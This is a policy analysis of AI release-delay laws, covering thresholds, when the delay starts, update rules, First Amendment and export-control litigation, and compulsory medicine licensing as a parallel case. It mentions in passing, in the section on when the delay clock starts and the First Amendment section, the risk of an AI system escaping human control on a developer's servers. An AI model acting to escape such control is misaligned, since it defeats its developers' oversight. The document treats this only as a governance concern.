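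A training-compute threshold avoids this problem because it applies to models that don't exist yet. It worked reasonably well while developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how this reliance on pretraining made regulation easier, because officials could track the few companies with enough chips and roughly predict how good a model would be from the computation used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

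The link between training compute and ability has since weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. That extra computation happens each time someone uses the model, so a training threshold doesn't count it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a Californian bill, vetoed that month, that set a threshold of 10^26 operations.

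Caputo's point that a company can gain dangerous abilities without a huge new training run has held up well, if Z.ai's account of how it built GLM-5.3 is accurate. Caputo was writing when reports suggested that gains from pretraining might be stalling. Those reports now look too pessimistic, since Anthropic still considered a six-week pause in pretraining a substantial sacrifice in November 2026.

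Developers would also argue about what counts as training. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 1.4 × 10^25 for later training, and 1.0 × 10^25 to have another model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 10.9 × 10^25 with the practice problems and 9.9 × 10^25 without them, so under a threshold of 10^26 the delay would apply only if the law counted them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions, such as whether to count failed training runs and what to do about a model that keeps learning after release. A legislature could answer all of them, but its answers would soon be outdated, and companies would have good reason to plan their training around them.

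One proposal is to regulate large developers instead of models, using a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. This makes sense for duties like security and reporting, but less so for a delay, which has to apply to particular releases. A large company would have to wait 90 days to release even a small translation model, which would achieve nothing, while a small company that had distilled a dangerous model could release it immediately.

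The remaining option is to measure the capability itself, for example by testing whether a model can break into a simulated network. This is closest to what the law is meant to delay, but the result depends on how the testers run the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scores rose substantially as models got larger budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write, and that the gain varied sharply between tests. It also noted that other tools or software might produce larger gains. So a model might stay under the threshold when tested with a small token budget and exceed it with a large one. It might also exceed the threshold a month after release, when somebody writes better software for running it.

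The table shows how each kind of rule would handle these changes.

| What the rule covers | An update | A smaller model trained from the first | Better software around the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model | Can escape under a new name | Escapes | Makes no difference |
| Training compute | Counts if the law adds later training to the total | Usually escapes | Makes no difference |
| Measured capability | Counts if officials test again | Counts if it scores high enough | Counts only if testers use similar software |

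A delay that applies only to "models" could also leave a loophole. Caputo notes that the AI Act covers models, although systems and agents that combine models with other software may become larger sources of risk. A developer might hold back its new model but sell a security product that runs on it.

A capability test seems best despite its weaknesses, with company spending or training compute used only to determine who has to take it. The law would need to set a generous token budget and a standard set of tools for the test, and testers should turn off the model's safeguards if the developer plans to publish the weights. The threshold should also be an absolute level of ability. The August framework reportedly covers "state-of-the-art" models, but a model can lose that status when a rival releases a better one, even though it is still just as good at hacking.

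Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can define dangerous properties well enough to use them as triggers. Their doubt is most convincing for properties like a tendency to deceive, because researchers still disagree about how to measure them, and less convincing for hacking, where testers can check whether an attack worked.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a law sets a public-release delay of 90 days. A developer finishes training a model on 1 January, starts using it internally on 1 February and gives it to selected users on 1 April. The table shows when the public could get the model, depending on which event starts the delay. The last column uses Commey's formula with the earlier assumptions that defenders need six months on average and adversaries find a substitute in about a year.

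| Starting event | End of the delay | Selected users' time before the public | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends, 1 January | 1 April | None | 0% |
| Internal use begins, 1 February | 2 May | 31 days | About 15% |
| Selected users get the model, 1 April | 30 June | 90 days | About 35% |

If the delay starts when training ends, the developer can comply fully with the law while giving defenders no extra time. The public would get the model on the same day as the hospitals and power companies that were supposed to prepare for it.

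The two earlier events are also easy to manipulate. Training doesn't have a clear end, because developers save many versions of a model and keep improving them. A company could declare an early version finished to start the clock, then release a better one when the delay ends. Internal use is hard for outsiders to verify, and starting the clock there would encourage companies to use new models internally sooner. That would be a bad incentive if the worry is that a system might escape human control on the developer's own servers.

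If the delay is meant to help defenders, selected access is the best event to start it. Outsiders can confirm when access begins, but the law would have to stop a developer from starting the clock by admitting one friendly customer. It could require the developer to offer access to everyone on a government list of important defenders. The clock should start when the developer makes the offer, whether or not they accept, because otherwise a hospital that was slow to respond could delay the public release. An official could then record the date, much as the FDA's approval sets the start of a drug's exclusivity.

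American policy already has a place where such a record could begin. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the June order allows developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. But that request shouldn't start the delay period by itself, because a company could file early and leave its partners waiting.

A delay on releasing open weights needs a different starting event. The obvious choice is the day the public first gets hosted access to the model, a date anyone can check. A developer without servers could offer the model through a cloud company, or the law could let the developer start the delay by giving the weights to a government tester.

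### Whether an update restarts the clock

Developers change their models often, and the drug disputes over what counts as new suggest that developers would argue about which changes should restart the delay. If the delay in the example is due to end on 30 June and every update restarts the 90 days, an update on 15 May would move the end date to 13 August, and another on 1 August would move it to 30 October. The developer would soon stop making updates during the delay, including those that improve safety.

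Restarting the clock every time a model changes would be a mistake. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new safety filter that the Commerce Department's AI testing body had examined, according to the law firm Steptoe. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to wait another 90 days because it had made the model safer.

A rule that no update restarts the delay would be just as bad, because a developer could wait out the delay with a mediocre model and then replace it with a far better one under the same name.

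A workable rule would restart the delay only when an update pushes a dangerous capability past another threshold. Officials should compare each update with the version that last completed a delay, so that a company can't avoid a new delay by releasing a series of small improvements. The new delay should also apply only to the updated version, much as the three-year exclusivity for a new use of a drug covers only that use. Users would keep the older model while they waited, and the developer would keep earning money from it.

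Outsiders could still train published weights further and release the result. Testers could allow for this by trying some further training themselves before the weights are published. They would miss some improvements, but a law that held the developer responsible for every improvement outsiders made would amount to a permanent ban on open weights.

### The First Amendment challenge

A developer that couldn't avoid an American delay could challenge it as a violation of freedom of speech. Its best argument would be that the delay is a prior restraint, a government measure that stops expression before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unlawful. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would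 have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

In 1979, a federal judge granted a prior restraint against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another newspaper had published similar information. An AI delay would be similarly hard to defend if a foreign lab published a comparable model, because the government could no longer argue that the restriction was preventing much harm.

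Courts haven't settled whether a model is speech. The closest case involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling isn't binding.

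Model weights look less like speech than Bernstein's program does. They are billions of numbers that no one can read, and they act as instructions to a machine. The code used to train a model and research papers about it are much closer to what Bernstein wrote. On this reasoning, a delay that covers only weights has a fairly good chance in court. A developer could reasonably reply that scientists need the weights to study and discuss the model, but that need would probably not make the numbers themselves expressive.

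A public-release delay is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than an open-weight delay, because it restricts hosted access, which mostly gives users text. Even if a model has no right to speak, people use it to write, and the First Amendment also protects those who want to read. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate outputs restrict speech because of its content and would fail in court.

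If a court found that the First Amendment applied, it would treat a rule requiring official approval before open release or hosted access as a licensing scheme. Under such a scheme, nobody may publish until an official agrees, and the official might refuse for bad reasons. So in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unprotected. It also required the court to decide promptly. Officials also need clear standards, so that they can't favour the speakers they like.

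The time limits in these cases are short. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that gave the city 50 to 57 days to go to court. Three years later it accepted a system for imported material that allowed 14 days to start a case and 60 days to finish it. A 90-day AI review without a judge would clearly fail this standard, and the 30 days in the American framework might too if they became compulsory.

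But these limits apply mainly when officials judge what somebody wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court didn't require the same safeguards for permits to hold large events in a park, because the rules didn't depend on what people would say. If an AI delay is also neutral toward content, the government needs only an important purpose and a rule that fits it reasonably well. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could cite that case to defend a delay based on an AI system's hacking ability.

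A delay based on whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen is legally more doubtful, because the test depends on the content of the text. The government would need a compelling purpose and a rule that restricts little more speech than necessary, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful methods of resolving disputes to two designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that either was about to attack. Preventing bioterrorism seems at least as strong a purpose, though judges may find the danger of AI escaping human control too speculative.

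A short fixed delay would have a better chance in court than an open-ended one. It restricts less, and if the law covers every model above a published threshold, officials can't use it to punish a critic. An open-weight delay also leaves people another way to use the model. But a fixed delay makes harmless models wait as long as dangerous ones, and a judge may ask why the government needs 90 days if it won't decide anything in that time. The government would have to answer that defenders are using the time, so evidence of actual repairs would also help it in court.

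The statute would be stronger still if a developer could ask a judge to end the delay early and the government had to justify the remaining days. Any extension should need a judge's approval. Bernstein's case shows how officials can get around a fixed limit without that approval. The export rules gave them 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the President, but set no deadline for the President, which the panel objected to in 1999.

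A very short delay, such as one month, may end before a court can rule on a challenge to it. Courts can still hear a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends too soon to be decided, but a later ruling wouldn't restore the time the developer lost.

### Export controls and the lawsuits of 2026

The June withdrawal order relied on export law, which was an odd choice for a model that people use over the internet. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring it to get a licence for certain exports. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the June order's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals.

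The main legal question was whether using Fable 5 counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. But a user of a hosted model sees only its answers, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

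The government's best reply is probably that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has warned. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, although distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

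The letter had other weaknesses. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but its restrictions also covered people from everywhere else. It did not explain which military uses the two models made possible.

Weights fit export law better, since anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But the law also exempts software that its maker has already made widely available. One rule would have controlled weights directly, but it covered only closed weights, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. So existing export law could probably stop an American lab from secretly sending its weights to a company in Beijing, but it is a poor basis for delaying open publication.

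On 23 June, Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes software for lawsuits, sued the government in Washington over the order, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond the laws on export controls, emergency powers and administrative procedure, and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models were "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects.

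No judge decided these questions. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, eight days after Legion sued. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion then dropped its case. The government could therefore try the same theory again, and the next company would have no precedent to rely on.

Two other lawsuits are easy to confuse with this one. In one, filed on 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy seeks records of the unpublished August framework, including the legal authority behind it (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). It doesn't ask the court to end the reviews.

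The other began when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. In late August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to fight the ruling, and Anthropic had a narrower case pending in another court. A developer might make a similar argument against a release delay that applied only to it, though this case wasn't about delays. A delay with the same length and threshold for everyone would be much harder to portray as retaliation.

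A general delay would almost certainly need a new statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and it would surely need that authority to decide when AI companies may sell their best products. Congress could set the length of the delay and let an agency choose the capability tests, but the agency would have to give reasons for each test and normally invite public comment before changing one. This process could easily take longer than the time between one lab's frontier releases. Congress could allow faster changes in emergencies, provided the agency still had to defend them in court.

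## How compulsory licences for medicines worked in practice

A legislature that fixes a period of protection may later want to give some people access before it ends. For medicines, the usual tool is a compulsory licence, which overrides the owner's patent. Governments have issued, announced or received requests for these licences about 150 times since 2001. Their experience offers some guidance on who could use a restricted AI capability during a delay. The licences have often lowered prices, but mainly where a factory somewhere was already making a copy of the medicine.

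### What Article 31 requires

Article 31 of the TRIPS agreement permits compulsory licences, sets minimum conditions for them, and leaves the rest to national law. Each country chooses the grounds for a licence and the office that grants it. Sometimes a generic maker applies to a patent office or a court, and sometimes a government authorises itself, or a company acting on its behalf, to use the patent.

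Before a generic maker can get a compulsory licence to copy a patented drug, it must ask the owner for an ordinary licence on reasonable terms and allow a reasonable time for an answer. In 2013 India's patent office refused to let a company copy the leukaemia drug dasatinib because the company hadn't made a credible attempt to negotiate. A government can skip the negotiation in an emergency, or if it wants the drug for public non-commercial use, such as treating patients in state hospitals.

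A compulsory licence can't be exclusive, so the patent owner may keep selling the drug. The owner must also receive "adequate remuneration in the circumstances of each case" (IPPT, *Article 31*), but the agreement sets no rate. A court or another independent authority can review both the licence and the payment.

A licence may last only as long as its purpose requires. The government can end it early once the circumstances that led to it are over and unlikely to return, but it must protect the licensee's legitimate interests. Without that protection, few companies would build a production line for a licence that might end in a year.

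### The Doha Declaration and the export route

In the first years of TRIPS, governments were nervous about using Article 31. The United States filed a complaint against Brazil over its licensing rules and later withdrew it. After the anthrax attacks of autumn 2001, American officials openly considered a compulsory licence for Bayer's antibiotic Cipro and obtained a large discount. *Trends in Compulsory Licensing of Pharmaceuticals Since the Doha Declaration* (Beall and Kuhn, 2012) describes how this looked like a double standard and helped put compulsory licensing on the agenda of the World Trade Organization's meeting in Doha that November.

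The Doha Declaration confirmed that every member may grant compulsory licences, choose the grounds and decide for itself what counts as a national emergency. This didn't change the law, but it made it harder to justify challenging a licence. The declaration also gave members on the United Nations list of least developed countries more time before they had to grant or enforce patents on medicines. Later extensions moved that deadline to 2033.

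Article 31 still limited exports by requiring licensees to produce mainly for their domestic market. A country without drug factories could issue a licence, but a foreign factory licensed by its own government couldn't lawfully produce mainly for that country. In 2003 members agreed to waive the restriction, and in 2017 the waiver became a permanent amendment, Article 31bis.

Under this export route, the importing country tells the World Trade Organization which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is one of the poorest members, it must also show that it can't make the drug itself. If the drug is patented there, the country must also issue its own compulsory licence. A manufacturer elsewhere then applies to its government for a licence covering only that quantity, and it must mark the product to help prevent diversion to richer markets.

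Only one shipment programme has ever completed all these steps. The Canadian company Apotex developed a pill combining three HIV drugs, and in 2007 Rwanda notified the World Trade Organization that it wanted to import it. The whole process took nearly four years, according to *TRIPS flexibilities help change policy and practice to increase access to medicines* (Dunn, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2026). Beall and Kuhn report that the pills still cost more than comparable Indian generics.

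The other four attempts also involved Canada, and none of them succeeded. Canadian law, unlike TRIPS, allows export licences only for products on a particular list, and officials never added the drugs in question. In 2021 Bolivia and a Canadian manufacturer tried to use the route for a Covid vaccine, but Canada could not grant the licence because the vaccine wasn't on the list.

This one programme isn't enough to judge the export route fairly. Until 2005 India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves, so a country could usually import an Indian copy without an export licence. The route matters more for newer drugs, which have Indian patents, but a procedure that takes four years is too slow to help in an epidemic.

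### Why the counts differ

Researchers disagree widely about how often governments have used compulsory licences.

| Study | Period | Cases found | Cases that ended in a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beall and Kuhn | 1995 to June 2011 | 24 | 12 |
| 't Hoen and colleagues | 2001 to 2016 | 100 | 81 |
| Dunn and colleagues | 2001 to 2024 | 149 | 91 |

The different periods explain only a small part of the gap. Beall and Kuhn began with news reports, because they also wanted to find threats that never became licences. They counted a case only if a government actively supported it, which excluded six demands by campaign groups. They also counted drugs that a government had dealt with together as one episode, so their 24 episodes cover 40 drug-country pairs, plus two licences for all HIV drugs.

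*Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018) used letters that journalists did not have access to, in which governments assure suppliers that they may deliver generics despite a patent. Agencies that buy medicines for poor countries keep these letters, and most of the licences they document attracted no attention. The study also counted requests from outside government. A third study, *Importance of the intellectual property system in attempting compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals*, found attempts at compulsory licensing in 24 countries between 1995 and 2014, after excluding four countries whose cases rested on documents that outsiders can't check.

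The larger counts seem more accurate about how often governments used the law. Beall and Kuhn's count is a better guide to public confrontations with drug companies. Even the larger counts don't show how many patients got a drug, because Dunn and colleagues count a licence as executed once a government has issued it, whether or not anyone bought the drug under it.

The letters also show how informal the system could be. In 26 cases, a government told a supplier that the drug had no patent in its territory. This was true in only four cases, but the generics arrived in the other 22 as well. Those 22 cases all involved HIV drugs, for which companies and governments had become more relaxed about enforcing patents.

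Since then, the use of compulsory licensing has shifted towards rich countries, which accounted for 15 percent of cases between 2005 and 2014 and 54 percent in the following decade. Apart from a burst of interest in Covid products, cases now mostly concern cancer, rare diseases and other conditions with expensive treatments. About 70 percent of cases from 2001 to 2016 ended in a licence, compared with a third of those from 2017 to 2024, although a quarter of the recent cases are still pending.

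### Thailand and the response to it

In November 2006 Thailand's health ministry issued a government-use licence for Merck's HIV drug efavirenz. Merck's version cost about 1,400 baht per patient per month, about twice as much as an Indian generic. In January 2007 the ministry issued licences for Abbott's HIV drug Kaletra and the heart drug Plavix. It set the royalty at 0.5 percent of the value of the generics sold.

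The companies complained that the ministry hadn't negotiated with them first. Article 31 didn't require it to, because the drugs were for the public health system, but the companies could still take their complaint to their own governments.

Abbott's response was unusually harsh. In March 2007 it withdrew its applications to register seven new medicines in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that patients could store without a refrigerator. Thailand could not use a compulsory licence to make Abbott register a product. The following month, after protests from patients' groups, Abbott offered Kaletra in more than 40 countries at $1,000 a year, compared with the about $2,200 Thailand had been paying.

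The US government put Thailand on its Priority Watch List, which names countries that it accuses of protecting intellectual property poorly. American officials cited the licences as one reason, but they also complained about pirated films and software. The listing carries no automatic penalty, but the government uses it to warn countries that trade measures may follow.

Thailand went on to approve licences for four cancer drugs in January 2008. It suspended the licence for the leukaemia drug Glivec when the manufacturer, Novartis, agreed to supply it free to patients in the public insurance scheme. The other three licences allowed Thailand to buy Indian generics, which saved more than $140 million over five years, according to *Financing Strategies to Facilitate Access to High-Cost Anticancer Drugs*. Such estimates depend on how much of each drug the country would have bought at the old price,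 so the cash saving may have been smaller, with more of the benefit going to patients who would otherwise have gone untreated.

### Brazil, India and Colombia

Brazil threatened to issue compulsory licences for years before it issued one. Beall and Kuhn list five Brazilian episodes between 2001 and 2009, all involving HIV drugs. Four ended in discounts without a licence. In the other, Brazil rejected Merck's offer of a 30 percent discount on efavirenz and issued a licence for the drug in May 2007.

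Merck had been charging $1.59 a tablet, or about $580 a year for each patient. With the discount, a year would have cost about $406, while Indian generics cost about $165. For the roughly 75,000 Brazilians taking the drug, the licence saved about $31 million a year compared with the old price and $18 million compared with the discounted price. The $18 million is a better measure of the licence's effect, because Brazil could have had the discount without it. The royalty was 1.5 percent, or about $2.50 per patient a year at the Indian price.

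In March 2012 India's patent office let the generic maker Natco copy Nexavar, a Bayer drug for kidney and liver cancer. Bayer had refused Natco an ordinary licence. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees a month ($5,500 at the time), and its product reached only around 2 percent of the patients who needed it. Natco had to sell its version for no more than 8,800 rupees a month and pay Bayer a royalty of 6 percent, which an appeal board later raised to 7. Bayer therefore received at most 616 rupees for each month of treatment Natco sold.

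The courts upheld the licence, but it didn't lead to many others. The patent office rejected the next two applications, and the Nexavar decision led to a special US review of India's patent policy, as 't Hoen and colleagues note. Dunn and colleagues report another Indian case in 2025, in which a generic maker received permission to keep supplying risdiplam, a drug for a rare muscle-wasting disease, during a patent lawsuit.

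In 2016 Colombia's government moved towards a compulsory licence for imatinib, which Novartis sells as Glivec. Switzerland, where Novartis is based, objected strongly, and American officials threatened to withdraw financial support for Colombia's peace process. Colombia didn't issue the licence, but it used the possibility of one to lower the drug's price.

Seven years later Colombia tried again with dolutegravir, an HIV drug from ViiV Healthcare. The health ministry declared access to the drug a matter of public interest in October 2023, and the patent office issued a government-use licence in April 2024. (Dunn and colleagues date the case to 2023, presumably because of the declaration.) The brand-name drug cost about $1,200 a year, but Colombia could buy generics through a regional health fund for less than $50.

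Generic makers could supply Colombia quickly because they already produced dolutegravir for poorer countries under voluntary licences. The Medicines Patent Pool, a United Nations-backed organisation, had negotiated these licences with ViiV. The pool's agreements often leave out middle-income countries like Colombia, but they allow generic makers to sell there if the government issues a compulsory licence.

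### March-in requests in the United States

The United States has a special kind of compulsory licence for inventions from publicly funded research. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own these inventions, but the agency that funded the research may "march in" and make the owner license the patent to others. It can do this if, for example, the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use or isn't reasonably meeting health or safety needs.

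Campaigners have mostly asked the government to use this power against high prices. They petitioned the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over the HIV drug Norvir after Abbott raised its price about fivefold in 2003, and over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi, which costs several times as much in the United States as in other rich countries. NIH refused both requests, reasoning that the owners had brought the inventions into use because the drugs were on sale and patients were taking them.

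No agency granted a march-in request in the law's first 45 years, and none seems to have done so in 2026. In December 2023 the Biden administration published draft guidance that would have let agencies consider price, but left office without finalizing it.

Even a successful petition might have achieved little. March-in rights cover only patents from federally funded research, so a company's other patents on the same drug could still keep competitors out. In 2010 patients with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, petitioned NIH over a shortage of the drug Fabrazyme after its maker had trouble at a factory. Their case fitted the law much better than a complaint about price, but NIH still refused, partly because another company would have needed years of trials before it could sell a replacement.

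A second American power is much broader and gets less attention. Under a law known as Section 1498, the government can use any US patent, or let a contractor use it, without asking or notifying the owner. The owner can sue for compensation but can't stop the use. Dunn and colleagues say the government uses this power extensively, mostly through standard clauses in its purchasing contracts. 't Hoen and colleagues report that in the 1960s and 1970s the United States and some European governments routinely bought medicines this way.

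The United States has overridden patents quite freely to meet the government's own needs, but hardly ever when patients asked it to lower a price. The march-in record therefore does not show a general reluctance to override patents.

### What licences and threats achieved

Of the 149 cases that Dunn and colleagues found, the government issued a licence in 91 and did not in 49, and nine are pending. In 23 of the 49 cases without a government licence, the patent owner offered something that improved access: a lower price in 14 cases, a voluntary licence in eight and a donation in one. So 114 of the 140 cases with a known outcome, or 81 percent, ended in a government licence or an offer from the patent owner.

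That figure probably overstates the policy's effect, because some companies might have cut their prices anyway and a small discount counts as much as a large one. The 32 cases started by campaign groups and patients' organisations are a better test, since the government wasn't already committed. Of the 25 no longer pending, three led to a licence and eight to a discount or donation, which is 44 percent. The campaigns also tend to involve harder targets, such as new drugs in rich countries, but the difference suggests that companies respond mainly to threats they believe.

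Vertex's cystic fibrosis drugs show how hard it can be to obtain a compulsory licence. The drugs can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient per year, and one estimate puts the cost of producing them, with strong generic competition, at 90 percent below the current list price. Six attempts since 2019, five of them started by campaigners, have led to two discounts but no licences so far.

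The strongest evidence that compulsory licences directly increased the supply of generics comes from HIV. By 2008, generics made up 95 percent by volume of the HIV medicines that international donors paid for. 't Hoen and colleagues credit compulsory licences and the Doha exemptions with helping to create and sustain generic competition. These legal protections mattered because suppliers feared lawsuits, and some African purchasing agencies had already received legal threats. But the licences didn't create the generic factories. Most were in India, and they had been able to make the drugs because India didn't yet patent them.

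Some sceptics thought patents were a minor obstacle in poor countries. Beall and Kuhn cite a study by Amir Attaran, who found patents in only 1.4 percent of the combinations of essential drugs and developing countries he examined. This is a fair point about older medicines, and it helps explain why 13 of Beall and Kuhn's 24 episodes were in upper-middle-income countries and only three were in the least developed countries. It doesn't apply to HIV drugs, which were both essential and widely patented.

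Thailand, Brazil, India and Colombia all came under pressure from the United States, Europe or both over compulsory licences, and Colombia gave way once. These were public disputes over profitable drugs in fairly large markets. By contrast, smaller countries issued dozens of licences for HIV drugs as part of ordinary purchasing, and hardly anyone outside the purchasing agencies noticed. Countries that expect retaliation may also never pursue a licence, and no database would record those cases.

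The usual objection to compulsory licences is that they weaken the incentive to develop new drugs. This objection is very weak for a licence in Rwanda, because drug companies earn so little there. It gets stronger as rich countries, whose patients and insurers pay for most research, issue a larger share of the licences.

### When data exclusivity blocks the copy

A compulsory licence removes only the patent barrier. The licensee may make the drug but can't sell it if data exclusivity still stops the regulator from approving the copy.

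Exclusivity rules became a practical concern in the European Union when governments there began considering compulsory licences for expensive new drugs. 't Hoen, Boulet and Baker argue that these rules can make a compulsory licence ineffective, and can even keep generics of unpatented drugs off the market. For example, the EU approved the hepatitis C cure sofosbuvir in January 2014, when a course of treatment cost tens of thousands of euros. If a member state had issued a compulsory licence for the patents in 2016, a generic maker would still have had to wait until January 2022 to apply for approval using the original data, and until January 2024 to sell its copy.

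Running new trials would cost the licensee far more than it is likely to earn from a temporary licence. It would also mean giving some patients a placebo or an inferior treatment to prove again that a drug works.

EU law already contained an exception for exports. A 2006 regulation lifts data exclusivity for medicines made under a compulsory licence for export to countries with public health problems. A factory in Spain could therefore have obtained approval to make a licensed copy for patients in Africa, but not for patients in Spain.

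The United States has the same gap. Neither march-in rights nor Section 1498 suspends the FDA's exclusivity periods, so a licensed copy of a recent drug might have to wait until those periods end. The problem would be most serious for biologics, which get 12 years of exclusivity.

### Europe's crisis licence

The EU has now tried to deal with this in two laws. The first, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), came into force on 19 January 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Access to inventions in EU emergencies* (2026). It allows the European Commission to issue a single compulsory licence for the whole EU. Previously, a company whose supply chain crossed several countries might have needed a licence from each.

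The Commission can use this power only after the EU has formally declared a crisis, such as a public health emergency. It must consult an advisory body, hear the patent owner and conclude that nothing else, including a voluntary agreement, would supply the product in time. The licensee may sell only within the EU. The licence expires automatically when the crisis ends, so the two sides don't have to argue about whether circumstances have changed.

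The rules on payment are more detailed than those in TRIPS. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the licensee's expected revenue, what the two sides would probably have agreed voluntarily and any public money that went into the invention. It also considers how much of its research costs the owner has already recovered. That last question requires the same difficult break-even calculation, but only to set a fee, not the length of a monopoly.

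The regulation leaves the suspension of data exclusivity to the second law, the wider reform of drug legislation that the EU published on 3 December 2026 (EMA, 2026). The regulation's introductory text recognises that exclusivity could make a crisis licence useless, and says that EU pharmaceutical law should provide for a suspension.

Under the reform, data exclusivity and market protection don't apply to the holder of a compulsory licence while the licence lasts, in the countries it covers. They still apply to every other generic maker. When the licence ends, they apply to the licensee again, and the owner gets no extra time to make up for the interruption.

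Lawyers have described the scope of this rule differently. King & Spalding's *Revision of the EU General Pharmaceutical Legislation* (2026) says that the suspension also covers licences under national law, while Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* mentions only licences under the crisis regulation. The difference matters because a dispute over the price of a cancer drug would rarely qualify as an EU-wide crisis. If Crowell & Moring's narrower description is right, a country in the position of the sofosbuvir example would still face the same obstacle.

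The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but King & Spalding expect most of its rules to apply only two years later. Suppose a pandemic began in March 2027 and the Commission licensed the patents on an antiviral that the EU had approved in 2024. If the suspension of data exclusivity follows the general timetable, a generic maker still couldn't rely on the original data until 2032. A member state could perhaps use its existing power to allow an unapproved medicine temporarily during an outbreak, but the EU would still lack the coordinated system that the regulation is meant to create.

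Pink Sheet's *US IPO Lays Into EU Plans To Cut Data Protection* reports that the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade group, also objected to the suspension, arguing that it could breach TRIPS. The argument doesn't look strong, since TRIPS sets no length for data protection and the EU would lift it only for a paying licensee. No one has tested the argument in a formal dispute, though.

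### When the maker lacks the know-how

Patents are supposed to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, but they often leave out things a manufacturer needs to know, such as how to get a reliable yield in a large reactor or keep a tablet stable for two years. Companies keep this knowledge as trade secrets, and a compulsory licence doesn't include it.

A competent generic maker can usually work out the missing steps for an ordinary chemical drug, but this takes time. Brazil wanted its government laboratory, Farmanguinhos, to produce efavirenz under the 2007 licence. The laboratory delivered its first tablets in early 2009, almost two years later, and Brazil relied on Indian imports in the meantime. Without those imports, Brazil would have had no generic efavirenz during that period, though the licence might still have led Merck to offer a better discount.

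Vaccines and biologics are much harder to copy than simple chemical drugs, because small changes in the manufacturing process can change the product. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its patents on Covid vaccines during the pandemic. This gave other companies roughly what a free compulsory licence would have given them, but no copy of its vaccine reached the public during the emergency. Afrigen, a South African company, worked from public information without Moderna's help and had made only laboratory quantities by early 2022. Removing the patent barrier wasn't enough, because Afrigen also needed know-how, large-scale equipment and its own trials.

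The EU's crisis regulation does almost nothing to give licensees the know-how they need. It doesn't oblige companies to disclose trade secrets, and it allows a licence only for a company that can already put the invention to use quickly. For a new kind of vaccine, there may be no such company apart from the owner and its partners. The drug industry would argue that forced disclosure can't be undone, because a rival would still know the process after the crisis. That is a good reason for caution, but without disclosure the licence will be least useful for the products Europe had most trouble obtaining in 2021.

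Compulsory licences have worked best when the licensee could already supply the drug without help. In 2016 a German court let Merck keep selling the HIV drug raltegravir after the Japanese company Shionogi sued it for patent infringement. Merck had developed the drug, held its approval and had been making it for years, so it needed only legal permission to continue. The Indian risdiplam case was similar, since the generic maker already had a product to sell.

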